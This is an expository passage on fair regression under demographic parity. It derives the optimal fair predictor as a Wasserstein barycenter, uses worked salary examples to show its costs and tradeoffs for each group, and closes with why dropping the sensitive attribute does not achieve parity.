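The argument relies on each prediction being a single number. If a model predicted both salary and working hours, there would be no single ranking of people to preserve. Xu and Strohmer (2023), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, point out that calculations with ranks do not extend to such cases and develop other methods for them.

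### The best common distribution

It remains to choose $\nu$. Let $q(u)$ be its value at rank $u$, and let $p_s$ be group $s$'s share of the population. The total added error is

$$\int_0^1 \sum_s p_s\,\big(Q_s(u)-q(u)\big)^2\,du .$$

Each rank contributes separately, so the best $q(u)$ is the number with the smallest weighted squared distance from the groups' predictions at that rank. This is the problem of the three job applicants again, and the answer is again the average:

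$$\bar Q(u)=\sum_s p_s\,Q_s(u).$$

A quantile function must never decrease as the rank increases. $\bar Q$ meets this condition because it is an average of functions that meet it, so solving the problem one rank at a time produces a valid distribution. This distribution is the barycenter of the group distributions. Xu and Strohmer compare it to the average of a set of points, except that each point is a whole distribution.

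Averaging quantile functions is different from pooling the groups. If all predictions are near 40 in one group and near 60 in another of equal size, the pooled population has two clusters, while the barycenter has a single cluster near 50.

The rule for a single guess also gives the penalty for choosing any other common distribution. At each rank, a value other than the average adds the square of its distance from the average. Adding up over ranks gives

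$$\sum_s p_s W_2^2(\nu_s,\nu)=\sum_s p_s W_2^2(\nu_s,\bar\nu)+W_2^2(\nu,\bar\nu),$$

where $\nu_s$ is the distribution of $f^*$ in group $s$ and $\bar\nu$ is the barycenter. The first term on the right is the unavoidable cost of parity, and the second is the extra cost of a poor choice.

Putting the pieces together, the most accurate predictor that satisfies demographic parity is

$$g^*(x,s)=\sum_{s'}p_{s'}\,Q_{s'}\Big(F_s\big(f^*(x,s)\big)\Big).$$

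Later work builds on this formula. For example, *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses it as the basis for causal fairness constraints.

### The prediction for one person

Suppose $f^*$ predicts a salary of 55 for a member of A. The inner part of the formula, $F_A(55)$, gives her rank, the 84th percentile of A. At that rank the prediction is 55 in A and 75 in B. The groups are equally large, so her fair prediction is the simple average, 65. A member of B with a prediction of 75 has the same rank in B, so his fair prediction is also 65.

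| Rank within the group | A before | B before | Both after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd percentile | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| 16th percentile | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Median | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| 84th percentile | 55 | 75 | 65 |
| 98th percentile | 60 | 90 | 75 |

At $z$ standard deviations above the group mean, the predictions are $50+5z$ in A and $60+15z$ in B, and their average is $55+10z$. The common distribution is therefore normal with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 10, and 6.7 percent of each group has a prediction above 70. Under $f^*$, 25.2 percent of B and almost nobody in A had a prediction above 70. After the mean shift, 15.9 percent of B and 0.1 percent of A did.

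A prediction of 45 stays the same in both groups, because it has the same rank in each. At lower ranks, A's predictions were higher than B's, so the correction lowers A's and raises B's. For a member of A at the 2nd percentile, the prediction drops from 40 to 35, even though A has the lower average.

Chzhen and colleagues describe the calculation by pairing each candidate with a counterpart who holds the same rank in the other group. The candidate's fair salary is a weighted average of the two market salaries, and the weight on the candidate's own is their group's share of all candidates. Salaries in the smaller group therefore move further towards those of their counterparts than salaries in the larger group do.

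### Order and average

The correction never reverses the order of two people in the same group. If $f^*$ is higher for one person than for another, the first person's rank is at least as high, and $\bar Q$ never falls as the rank rises. Chzhen and Schreuder find this property particularly attractive, and note that earlier work on classification called it "rational ordering". It comes from matching ranks, so it would hold for any common distribution, including a badly chosen one. (It generally fails for the best unaware predictor, as Divol and Gaucher prove.)

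The order of people from different groups can change, however. A prediction of 55 for a member of A rises to 65, while a prediction of 70 for a member of B falls to 61.7.

The overall average stays the same. Averaging $\bar Q(u)$ over all ranks gives the mean of the common distribution, and since $\bar Q$ is itself a weighted average of the $Q_s$,

$$\int_0^1\bar Q(u)\,du=\sum_s p_s\int_0^1 Q_s(u)\,du=\sum_s p_s m_s ,$$

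where $m_s$ is the average of $f^*$ in group $s$. The sum on the right is the average of $f^*$ over the whole population, so an employer who adopts the fair salaries pays the same total as before.

The total salary bill stays the same, even though Chzhen and colleagues find that paying a candidate and one counterpart fairly costs more than their market salaries whenever the one in the larger group earns more. Suppose A makes up 20 percent of the workforce and B the rest, and the person at the median earns 50 in A and 60 in B. The common distribution then has a mean of 58, and these two people cost 116 together instead of 110. But there are four members of B for every member of A, so the gain of 8 in A is offset by four losses of 2 in B.

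The average is unchanged only if the weights in the formula are the actual group shares. Chzhen and Schreuder let users choose other weights, and discuss three options for a population with a small minority and a large majority. With A at 20 percent of the workforce, the options give these results:

| Weights on A and B | Common mean | Common standard deviation | Change in average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
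| Group shares (0.2, 0.8) | 58 | 13 | 0 |
| Equal (0.5, 0.5) | 55 | 10 | −3 |
| Inverse of group shares (0.8, 0.2) | 52 | 7 | −6 |

With group shares as weights, the minority's predictions change more than the majority's. Inverse weights shift most of the change to the majority, and the employer saves money at the majority's expense. Chzhen and Schreuder leave the choice of weights to people who know the application. By the identity above, though, equal weights add 18 to the population's mean squared error compared with group shares, and inverse weights add 72.

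### What happens when predictions tie

The theorem assumes that no single value of $f^*$ has positive probability within any group. Without this condition, many members of a group can share the same value and therefore the same rank. The formula then gives them all the same new prediction, even when parity requires their predictions to differ.

Suppose groups A and B are equally large. Everyone in A has the same record and a prediction of 50, while half of B has a prediction of 40 and the other half 60. Averaging each half of B with A's 50 gives a barycenter with half its weight on 45 and half on 55. The formula correctly moves B's predictions from 40 to 45 and from 60 to 55. But everyone in A has a cumulative share of 1, so the formula assigns them all 55, which violates parity.

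Le Gouic and colleagues solve this with randomisation. A tied value occupies a range of ranks, and each person with that value draws a rank at random from the range. In the example, a coin toss gives half of A a prediction of 45 and the other half 55, which restores parity. Everyone's prediction then moves by 5, which adds 25 to the mean squared error. A rule without randomness would have to give everyone in A the same number, and parity would then require that number for everyone in B too. The best such number is 50, which adds 50 to the mean squared error.

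Chzhen and colleagues get a similar effect by adding a tiny amount of random noise to every prediction before computing ranks. This is useful because many models produce ties. A decision tree, for instance, predicts the same number for everyone who reaches the same leaf.

Breaking ties at random can give two colleagues with identical records salaries that differ by 10 thousand. If tied people differ in some recorded respect, such as length of service, an employer can use that to break the tie instead. Who gets the higher value doesn't affect the squared error, because tied people have the same $f^*$.

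### Equal rank and equal merit

Chzhen and colleagues state the principle behind the formula, which is that candidates with the same rank in their groups' market salaries should receive the same salary. Many people would reject this principle. Under it, a member of A and a member of B who both have a market salary of 55 receive 65 and 51.7 respectively, although the best available prediction for them was the same.

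Rank also depends on who else is in the group. If ten members of A with lower predictions than a colleague's left, and ten people with higher predictions replaced them, her rank in A and her fair salary would both fall, even though her record had not changed.

Xu and Strohmer defend the principle as a form of proportional equality, an idea they trace to Plato and Aristotle. In their example, a university admits students on a test score alone, and the optimal fair rule admits the same percentage of top scorers from each racial group. They also use the principle to answer a common criticism of demographic parity, that an institution could satisfy it by selecting carelessly from one group. The poor results of those selected would then seem to confirm a prejudice against the group. The most accurate fair rule prevents this because it selects the people with the highest predictions in every group.

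Whether equal rank means equal merit depends on why the groups differ. Suppose A and B have the same mix of skills, and employers underpay A but still pay its more skilled members more than its less skilled ones. A person's salary rank in A then matches their skill rank, and giving equal salaries to people of equal rank undoes the discrimination. Suppose instead that A is younger and salaries rise with experience. The person at the 84th percentile of A then has less experience than the person at the 84th percentile of B, yet both get the same fair salary. An employer cannot determine from market salaries alone which case applies.

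However, this is an objection to parity itself, because it would apply even if accuracy were unimportant. Suppose a predictor satisfies parity and keeps the order within each group. A person at rank $u$ under $f^*$ is still at rank $u$ under this predictor, and parity requires the prediction at rank $u$ to be the same in every group, so people of equal rank must get equal predictions. An employer who wants parity but rejects equal predictions for equal ranks has to rank some people below colleagues in their own group whose $f^*$ is lower. A more promising response is to weaken the demand for parity, for example by requiring it only among people with similar experience.

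### When the common distribution has an unsuitable shape

The barycenter takes its shape from the predictions, even when that shape doesn't suit the task. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023) object in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees* that this leaves no room for expert knowledge, such as a university's expectation that grades follow a bell curve. They also warn that the barycenter can preserve bias within a group. For example, correcting only for sex may leave women with darker skin at a disadvantage relative to other women.

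The correction can spread a division within one group to another. Suppose groups A and B are again equally large. Predictions in A are spread evenly between 49 and 51, while half of those in B are close to 40 and the other half close to 80. The barycenter then has one cluster near 45 and another near 65. Two members of A with predictions of 49.9 and 50.1 are on either side of A's median, so their fair predictions are about 45 and 65. The correction increases the difference between them from 0.2 to about 20.

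Hu and colleagues let the user choose a family of distributions, such as the normal distributions. Their method first computes the barycenter, then finds the member of the family closest to it in Wasserstein distance, and finally uses each person's rank to assign them a value from that distribution. In the example, the closest normal distribution has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of about 8.3. The two members of A now get about 54 and 56. Average pay does not change, and the mean squared error rises by about another 37.

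Hu and colleagues bound the total added error by twice the sum of the error that parity alone adds and the squared W2 distance between the chosen family and the barycenter. For a single numerical prediction, the identity given earlier shows that the added error equals this sum exactly, without the factor of two. It also shows that choosing the member of the family closest to the barycenter in W2 is optimal, whereas they present this choice as an approximation.

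They tested the method on attributes that the correction could not use. With US census data on public health coverage, the correction could use only whether a person earned less than $45,000, but they also measured the disparity for people who earned less than $15,000. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is higher when a classifier finds more of the positive cases with fewer false alarms.

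| Public coverage task | No correction | Barycenter | Chosen shape (beta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity, attribute used in the correction | 0.586 | 0.016 | 0.038 |
| Disparity, hidden attribute | 0.328 | 0.213 | 0.120 |
| F1 score | 0.538 | 0.516 | 0.513 |

The chosen shape nearly halved the hidden disparity that the barycenter left, with almost no loss of accuracy. In a second test, on risk scores for violent reoffending, the barycenter did not reduce a hidden disparity between age groups, while a normal shape cut it from 0.116 to 0.045. However, the age-disparity estimates for the original scores and the barycenter were very noisy, with standard errors above 0.08.

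Choosing the shape of the common distribution does not change anyone's rank within their group, a limit that these results do not show. Members of a disadvantaged subgroup therefore keep the ranks that $f^*$ gave them, although the method can bring people's predictions closer together.

A third experiment, on wages, suggests that information about a distribution's shape from another source is most useful when the training data are poor. Hu and colleagues fitted a skewed distribution to fair predictions of log wages in California, then used it to correct a model for Texas, with artificial errors added to different shares of the model's training data. With no added errors, the correction raised the mean squared error slightly, from 0.553 to 0.569. With errors in half of the training data, it lowered the mean squared error from 1.87 to 1.74, and with errors in three quarters of it, from 5.70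 to 4.76.

### Other ways of measuring error

Only parts of the derivation depend on squared error. Feng and colleagues show how far it extends to other loss functions, which are formulas for how bad a given error is. Let $C(x,q)$ be the expected loss from predicting $q$ for a person whose best unconstrained prediction is $x$. They assume that the distribution of a person's outcome depends on the record only through $x$, and that

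$$\frac{\partial^2 C(x,q)}{\partial x\,\partial q}<0 .$$

This condition does the work of the swapping argument. Under it, putting two people back in order never raises the expected loss. For squared error the derivative is $-2$. The best fair predictor then still applies one common quantile function to each person's rank, so it keeps the order within groups. The loss function affects only the value at each rank, which is the $q$ that minimises

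$$\sum_s p_s\,C\big(Q_s(u),q\big).$$

The same weighted average minimises cross-entropy, a common loss for predicted probabilities. In Poisson regression, which predicts counts, the shared expected count is the weighted average of the groups' expected counts.

Minimizing absolute error gives a median instead of an average, and in general there is no formula for it. In the salary example with equal groups and normally distributed noise around each prediction, the value at the 84th percentile is still 65, because the combined distribution is symmetric around the midpoint of 55 and 75. If A makes up 20 percent of the workforce and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the median is about 73.4, while the weighted average is 71. The median is closer to the larger group's prediction than the average is, and total pay is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

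Using the formula for squared error with a different loss can therefore reduce accuracy. Feng and colleagues tested this with quantile regression, which predicts, for example, the level that an outcome exceeds a quarter of the time. They minimised the quantile loss directly, whereas an earlier method looks for the fair predictor with the smallest squared distance from the unconstrained one. On data about violent crime in US communities, their method achieved a lower loss than the earlier one while keeping the KS distance low.

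## How much squared error equal distributions add, and to whom

The theorem behind the best fair predictor also gives the error that it adds. As Chzhen and colleagues and Le Gouic and colleagues both prove, the price of parity is the squared W2 distance from each group's distribution of $f^*$ to the barycenter, averaged over the population:

$$\min_{g\ \text{fair}}\ \mathbb{E}(f^*-g)^2=\sum_s p_s\,W_2^2(\nu_s,\bar\nu).$$

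For two groups there is a simpler version that needs only the distance between them. Let $p$ be A's share of the population. At every rank, a member of A moves a fraction $1-p$ of the way towards the counterpart in B, and the counterpart moves a fraction $p$ of the way towards A. The mean squared move is therefore $(1-p)^2W_2^2$ in A and $p^2W_2^2$ in B, where $W_2$ is the distance between the two groups. Weighting each by the size of its group gives

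$$p(1-p)^2\,W_2^2+(1-p)p^2\,W_2^2=p(1-p)\,W_2^2 .$$

In the salary example, $W_2^2=200$ and the groups are equally large, so full parity adds $\tfrac14\times 200=50$ to the mean squared error.

With more than two groups, the added squared error is the sum of $p_sp_{s'}W_2^2(\nu_s,\nu_{s'})$ over all pairs of groups. If a third group, C, has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 10, and all three groups are the same size, the added error is 33.3. C already has the common distribution, so its predictions don't change, and all the added error is in the predictions for A and B.

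Chzhen and Schreuder use the same expression to define the unfairness of any predictor, with that predictor's group distributions in place of those of $f^*$. The squared error that parity adds then equals the unfairness of $f^*$. This equality does not hold when unfairness is measured by the KS distance or total variation.

### The parts due to means, spreads and shapes

To split the price, write each group's quantile function as

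$$Q_s(u)=m_s+\sigma_s z_s(u),$$

where $m_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $f^*$ in the group, and $z_s$ is the quantile function after rescaling to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difference between the groups at rank $u$ is then

$$(m_B-m_A)+\big(\sigma_B z_B(u)-\sigma_A z_A(u)\big).$$

Squaring this and averaging over ranks removes the cross term, because $z_A$ and $z_B$ both average zero. Since $z_A^2$ and $z_B^2$ both average one, the second bracket contributes $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$, where $\rho$ is the average of $z_A(u)z_B(u)$. Rearranging gives

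$$W_2^2=(m_B-m_A)^2+(\sigma_B-\sigma_A)^2+2\sigma_A\sigma_B(1-\rho).$$

*Basic statistics for distributional symbolic variables* (2011) calls the three terms location, size and shape. *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation* (2026) uses the same split but calls the first term "bias". $\rho$ is the correlation between the two groups' predictions at equal ranks. It is never negative, because both quantile functions rise with rank. When the distributions differ only in position and width, as two normal distributions do, $\rho$ equals 1 and the third term is zero.

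The first term determines how much squared error mean parity adds. If a predictor has the same average $m$ in every group, then by the split its squared W2 distance from $f^*$ in group $s$ is at least $(m_s-m)^2$. A uniform shift achieves this minimum, and the best choice of $m$ is the overall average. Mean parity between two groups therefore adds $p(1-p)(m_B-m_A)^2$ to the squared error. The other two terms, multiplied by $p(1-p)$, are the further error added by matching the whole distributions.

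| Salary example, equal groups | Squared W2 | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 100 | 25 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 100 | 25 |
| Difference in shape | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 50 |

Mean parity adds 25 to the squared error and full parity adds 50. The factor of two is specific to these numbers. If the groups' distributions differed only in position, the two criteria would add the same amount.

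At the other extreme, all of the added error can come from differences in the distributions' shapes. In the earlier example with predictions of 45 and 65 in one group and of 35, 55 and 75 in the other, the means and variances match, so mean parity adds no error. But the predictions differ by 10 at every rank, so the squared W2 distance is 100. With equally large groups, full parity adds 25 to the mean squared error if the employer breaks ties at random.

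The shape term tends to be small for smoother distributions. The correlation $\rho$ is 0.98 between a normal and a uniform distribution, and 0.90 between a normal and an exponential one, which has a long tail on one side. If both groups have a standard deviation of 10 and the same mean, these differences in shape add about 1 and 5, respectively, to the squared error.

### Noise and the size of the price

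Noise in the outcome does not affect the price, but it does affect how large the price looks next to the total error.

| Variance of the noise | Error of $f^*$ | Error with parity | Variance explained by $f^*$ | Variance explained with parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 67% |
| 25 | 25 | 75 | 86% | 57% |
| 400 | 400 | 450 | 27% | 18% |

The predictions are identical in the second and third rows, but parity triples the error in the second and raises it by an eighth in the third. A small percentage rise in error may therefore mean that the groups have similar predictions, or that the outcome is hard to predict.

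The amount of noise depends on what the employer records. With any set of features, an aware predictor's average in each group equals that group's average outcome, so mean parity adds 25 to the squared error. The error added by equalizing the spread does depend on the features. If the employer knew only each person's group, $f^*$ would be 50 for everyone in A and 60 for everyone in B, and equalizing the distributions would add only 25.

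Better data can thus increase the squared error that demographic parity adds, even though it never makes the best fair predictor less accurate. When only the group is known, the fair predictor gives everybody 55 and has a mean squared error of 150 plus the original noise. With the full records, its error is 50 plus the same noise. The additional features reduce the error of $f^*$ by 125 and that of the fair predictor by 100, so the difference between the two grows by 25.

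Full parity adds no squared error exactly when $f^*$ has the same distribution in every group. Equal distributions of outcomes are not enough. Suppose outcomes in both groups are normal with a mean of 55 and a variance of 250, but the employer's records are more informative about B. In A, $f^*$ has a variance of 25 and the noise has a variance of 225. In B, $f^*$ has a variance of 225 and the noise has a variance of 25. The outcomes are then independent of the group, yet full parity still adds $\tfrac14(15-5)^2=25$ to the mean squared error. Without parity, most people in A receive predictions near the average, while many people in B receive very high or very low ones because the records distinguish them better from one another.

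### The smaller group's share of the error

The population average hides how unevenly the error falls on the groups. With two groups, the calculation above means that the mean squared error in group $s$ rises by

$$(1-p_s)^2\,W_2^2 .$$

Keeping the two salary distributions and changing only the size of A gives these results:

| A's share of the population | Rise in A | Rise in B | Rise in the population |
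|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20% | 128 | 8 | 32 |
| 1% | 196 | 0.02 | 2 |

As A gets smaller, the population's average squared error rises less and A's rises more. When A is 20 percent of the population, the average added squared error is 16 times as large for members of A as for members of B. A group with a share $p$ of the population bears a share $1-p$ of the total added error, so A bears 80 percent of it. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, warns that overall accuracy can therefore seem almost unchanged while the minority's accuracy falls sharply.

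For A, however, much of this error consists of higher predicted pay. With A at 20 percent, its median prediction rises from 50 to 58. (Whether moving away from market salaries counts as a loss depends on what the market salaries measure.)

The added error also varies within each group. When the groups are equally large, the prediction for a person $z$ standard deviations above the group mean moves by $5+5z$, upwards in A and downwards in B. The squared change is zero at the 16th percentile, 25 at the median and 225 at the 98th percentile. Just over half of the total squared change comes from people above the 84th percentile, who make up about a sixth of each group. Mean parity moves everyone's prediction by 5 instead.

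### Who counts for how much

An employer can shift the error between groups by choosing different weights for the common distribution. If A has weight $w$ and B has weight $1-w$, the error rises by $(1-w)^2W_2^2$ in A and $w^2W_2^2$ in B, whatever the size of the groups. The sizes matter only for the population's error. With A at 20 percent:

| Weights on A and B | Rise in A | Rise in B | Rise in the population |
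|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares (0.2, 0.8) | 128 | 8 | 32 |
| Equal (0.5, 0.5) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Inverse of group shares (0.8, 0.2) | 8 | 128 | 104 |

Weighting the groups by their population shares gives the smallest increase in squared error for the population as a whole. Equal weights give the smallest increase for the worse-affected group, because any other weights push one group's increase above 50. Equal weights also minimise the unweighted average of the two groups' increases.

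Chzhen and Schreuder average the groups' errors with the same weights they use to build the barycenter, so each row of the table is optimal for its own weights. When the weights are the group shares, every person counts equally. With equal weights, an error for one member of A matters as much as the same error for four members of B, and with inverse weights, as much as the same error for 16.

Zhao recommends judging models by a balanced error rate, which averages the two groups' errors without weighting them by group size. For squared loss, Zhao's version averages the root mean squared errors. In the noiseless salary example, these are $(1-w)W_2$ and $wW_2$, which add up to $W_2$ for every $w$. The balanced rate is therefore the same in all three rows of the table, even though one group's error is much larger than the other's in two of them. An average of the mean squared errors would instead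 be lowest at equal weights, as would Zhao's version if both groups had the same positive amount of noise.

### The loss of calibration

Average error does not show its direction. A predictor is calibrated within groups if, among the members of a group who receive a prediction of $r$, the average outcome is also $r$. The best unconstrained predictor has this property, since each of its predictions is an average outcome. The fair predictor loses it. With equal groups, the outcomes behind each fair prediction are as follows:

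| Fair prediction | Average outcome in A | Average outcome in B |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 30 |
| 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 55 | 50 | 60 |
| 65 | 55 | 75 |
| 75 | 60 | 90 |

On average, the fair predictor overestimates group A by 5 and underestimates group B by 5. The errors are larger near the top, and below 45 they have the opposite sign. If A is 20 percent of the population and the weights are the group shares, the average overestimate for A is 8 and the average underestimate for B is 2.

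No predictor can satisfy demographic parity and be calibrated within each group unless the groups have the same average outcome. Calibration makes the average prediction in each group equal that group's average outcome, while parity requires the average predictions to be equal across groups. Mean parity, which requires only equal average predictions, conflicts with calibration for the same reason.

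del Barrio and colleagues give a factorisation that extends the argument to whole distributions. Within a group, the joint distribution of predictions and outcomes is the distribution of predictions multiplied by the distribution of outcomes given the prediction. Parity makes the first factor the same in every group. Suppose a given prediction also implied the same distribution of outcomes in every group. Then the second factor would be the same too, and outcomes would be independent of the group. If outcomes do depend on the group, any predictor that satisfies parity must therefore give some predictions that mean different things in different groups.

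In the salary example, anyone who knows a person's group can undo the correction. A fair prediction of 65 corresponds to an $f^*$ of 55 in A and 75 in B, and every other fair prediction can be converted back in the same way. Recalibrating the fair predictions separately in each group therefore restores $f^*$ and the original disparity.

### A limit on both groups' errors

Zhao proves that parity forces a minimum amount of error on the two groups together. If $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are a predictor's root mean squared errors in the two groups, and the predictor satisfies parity, then

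$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\ \ge\ W_2(Y_A,Y_B),$$

where $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ stand for the distributions of actual outcomes in the groups. When the two distributions differ, at least one group must have an error of half the distance between them or more.

The proof takes two steps. First, a group's root mean squared error is at least the W2 distance between its outcomes and its predictions, because the error matches each outcome with the same person's prediction, while W2 uses the matching with the smallest squared differences. Second, W2 obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between A's outcomes and B's outcomes is at most the sum of their distances to any third distribution. Under parity, both groups have the same distribution of predictions, which can serve as that third distribution. The distances from A's and B's outcomes to it are at most the groups' root mean squared errors,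 $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$, so $\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B$ is at least the W2 distance between the two groups' outcomes.

Zhao states the theorem for unaware predictors but notes that the proof still works with a different rule for each group, so the theorem also covers aware predictors.

The salary example attains the bound if there is no noise, so that outcomes equal $f^*$. The distance between the groups is then $\sqrt{200}\approx 14.1$. If the groups are the same size, each has an error of $\sqrt{50}\approx 7.1$, and the two errors add up to 14.1. If A makes up 20 percent of the population and the groups are weighted by their shares, A's error is $\sqrt{128}\approx 11.3$ and the other group's is $\sqrt 8\approx 2.8$, which also add up to 14.1.

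Unlike the barycenter formula, the theorem does not require predictions to vary continuously, and it has versions for other error measures. The version for mean absolute error replaces W2 with W1, so in the noiseless salary example the two groups' mean absolute errors must add up to at least 11.7.

Two of the bounds Zhao derives from it are weaker than necessary. The first is that the groups' mean squared errors add up to at least half the squared gap between their average outcomes. That is 50 in the example, but the smallest possible sum is 100. The bound is too low because it leaves out the difference in spread. The second is that the population's root mean squared error is at least the smaller group's share times $W_2$. If A makes up 20 percent of the population, this bound is 2.8, but the smallest possible error is $\sqrt{32}\approx 5.7$.

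Noise makes the theorem itself less informative, because it counts towards the errors on the left. If the noise has a variance of 400 in both groups, the outcomes are about 10.9 apart, but the errors of $f^*$ alone add up to 40, so the theorem doesn't show how much error parity adds. Zhao also gives a lower bound on the rise in root mean squared error for noisy outcomes, which subtracts twice the sum of the errors due to noise. In the salary example, this bound is negative once the noise has a standard deviation above about 3.5 thousand in each group.

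For squared error there is a simple repair, which is to apply the same two steps to $f^*$ instead of the outcomes. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the amounts that a fair predictor adds to the mean squared error in the two groups, then

$$\sqrt{d_A}+\sqrt{d_B}\ \ge\ W_2(\nu_A,\nu_B).$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 14.1 at any level of noise, and the best fair predictor attains it.

### Which coefficients produce the price

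In a linear model, the price can be traced to the coefficients. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* considers outcomes of the form

$$Y=\beta\cdot X+\gamma S+\beta_0+\text{noise},$$

where the features are normally distributed in each group, with a mean vector $\mu_s$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_s$ that may differ between groups. The predictions $f^*$ are then normal too. Their mean in group $s$ is $\beta\cdot\mu_s+\gamma s+\beta_0$, and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma_s\beta}$. There is no shape term, so the price is the variance of the group means plus the variance of the group standard deviations. Expanding the first variance gives four terms:

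$$\underbrace{\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(S)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\beta\cdot\mu_S)}_{\text{indirect}}+\underbrace{2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(S,\beta\cdot\mu_S)}_{\text{interaction}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma_S\beta}\big)}_{\text{structural}} .$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ on group membership affects only the gap in means, while the coefficients $\beta$ on the other features affect both that gap and the difference in spread.

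The salary example fits this model with one feature, the score on a skills test. Suppose each point adds 0.5 thousand to a person's salary, and members of B earn 6 thousand more than members of A with the same score. Scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 in A, and a mean of 108 and a standard deviation of 30 in B. Salaries then have the same distributions as before, with a mean of 50 thousand and a standard deviation of 5 thousand in A, and a mean of 60 thousand and a standard deviation of 15 thousand in B.

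| Source of the price, equal groups | Amount |
|---|---|
| Direct: B's extra 6 thousand | 9 |
| Indirect: B's higher average score | 4 |
| Interaction of the two | 12 |
| Structural: B's wider spread of scores | 25 |
| Total | 50 |

The interaction is the largest part of the mean gap because the added squared error depends on the square of B's total lead, 10, which is the sum of 6 from one source and 4 from the other. If the sources worked in opposite directions, the interaction would be negative. Suppose employers paid members of B 4 thousand less for the same score. The average salaries would then be equal, with a direct term of 4, an indirect term of 4 and an interaction of −8. Mean parity would hold without adding any squared error, even though employers paid people with the same score differently because of their group.

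The structural term measures how widely the predictions spread. The paper describes it as a difference in how certain the model's predictions are for each group, but it also assumes that the noise has the same variance in every group, which makes $f^*$ equally accurate for all of them.

The spread of a group's predictions depends on the correlations between features as well as their variances. Suppose each of a model's two features contributes a standard deviation of 10 to the predictions in both groups. If the features are uncorrelated in A and have a correlation of 0.5 in B, the predictions have standard deviations of 14.1 in A and 17.3 in B. An auditor who compared the groups one feature at a time would miss this difference. If the groups are the same size, parity adds about 2.5 to the mean squared error, even if the average predictions match.

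To estimate how much squared error each feature adds, the paper replaces the square root in the structural term with a linear approximation, which gives 20 instead of the exact 25 for the skills test. It then sums the features' separate contributions, assuming that the features are uncorrelated within each group. That assumption is not enough to justify the sum, because gaps in different features' averages also combine before squaring. If two features each put B ahead by 2 thousand and the groups are equal in size, each feature contributes 1 separately, but together they contribute 4.

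*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* also derives the coefficients of the best fair predictor. Each group's slopes are multiplied by the ratio of the average standard deviation to the group's own. In the example, the average standard deviation is 10, so an extra point on the test adds 1 thousand to the prediction in A and about 0.33 thousand in B, compared with 0.5 thousand in both before the correction. The difference in slopes removes the structural term, and new intercepts remove the gap in means.

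If the features have the same distribution in every group, the slopes need no correction. Chzhen and Schreuder study this case, in which the groups differ only in their intercepts. The best fair predictor gives everyone the average intercept, and mean parity and full parity add the same amount of squared error.

Deleting the group coefficient is generally not enough to equalize the distributions. If the employer in the example kept the slope of 0.5 and stopped paying members of B the extra 6 thousand, the direct and interaction terms would disappear. But the average salaries would still differ by 4 thousand because of the test scores, and the standard deviations would still be 5 and 15 thousand, so 29 of the original disparity of 50 would remain.

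## Predicting without the sensitive attribute

The best fair predictor described so far uses each person's rank within their own group, so it needs their group as an input. Many organisations lack that information when they make a prediction, perhaps because they never asked for it or applicants declined to give it. Others have it but are not allowed to use it. Developers usually still need group labels for a sample of people, to train the model and to check it for parity.

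The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is an example of a legal restriction. It forbids lenders in the United States to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics, and Regulation B implements it. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed or narrowed three of the regulation's protections, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from an organisation that represents plaintiffs challenging the changes. They sued on October 29, and theirs was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. In June the bureau had also withdrawn a 2020 advisory opinion on special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for disadvantaged groups, according to Lee (2026), *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*.

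*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August. These claims concern practices that appear neutral but harm one group more than others. None of these changes repeals the Act's own ban on discrimination, so lenders still have a reason to keep race out of their models, but they have less reason to worry about unequal results.

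Zhao (2021) cites Article 22(4) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. It prohibits basing automated decisions with legal or similarly important effects on certain personal data, such as race or religious belief, with exceptions for explicit consent and substantial public interest.

### Why leaving the attribute out is not enough

In the skills-test example, salaries rise by 0.5 thousand per point, and members of B earn an extra 6 thousand. An employer who removes the group from the data and refits the model gets the best unaware predictor, the average salary at each score:

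$$\eta(x)=\mathbb{E}(Y\mid X=x)=0.5x+6\,\mathbb{P}(B\mid X=x).$$

The second term estimates a person's group from their score. Among people who score 100, 24 percent belong to B, and the prediction is 51.5. Among those who score 130, 96 percent belong to B, because high scores are rare in A, and the prediction is 70.7. Although the model is not given the attribute, its predictions for high scorers include nearly all of B's extra 6 thousand.

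Other features can encode group membership in the same way. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives geographic location as an example and concludes that omitting the sensitive attribute removes explicit bias but is generally not enough for fairness.

Parity can fail even if employers pay both groups equally for the same record. Suppose a company has 400 employees from group A and 400 from group B, each of whom trained at one of four colleges. Everyone from the same college earns the same salary.

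| College | Members of A | Members of B | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| East | 180 | 120 | 50 |
| South | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| West | 120 | 180 | 60 |

A model given only the college predicts every salary perfectly. It predicts 50 for 65 percent of A and 35 percent of B, so the KS distance between the two groups' predictions is 0.3.

### Two numbers per person

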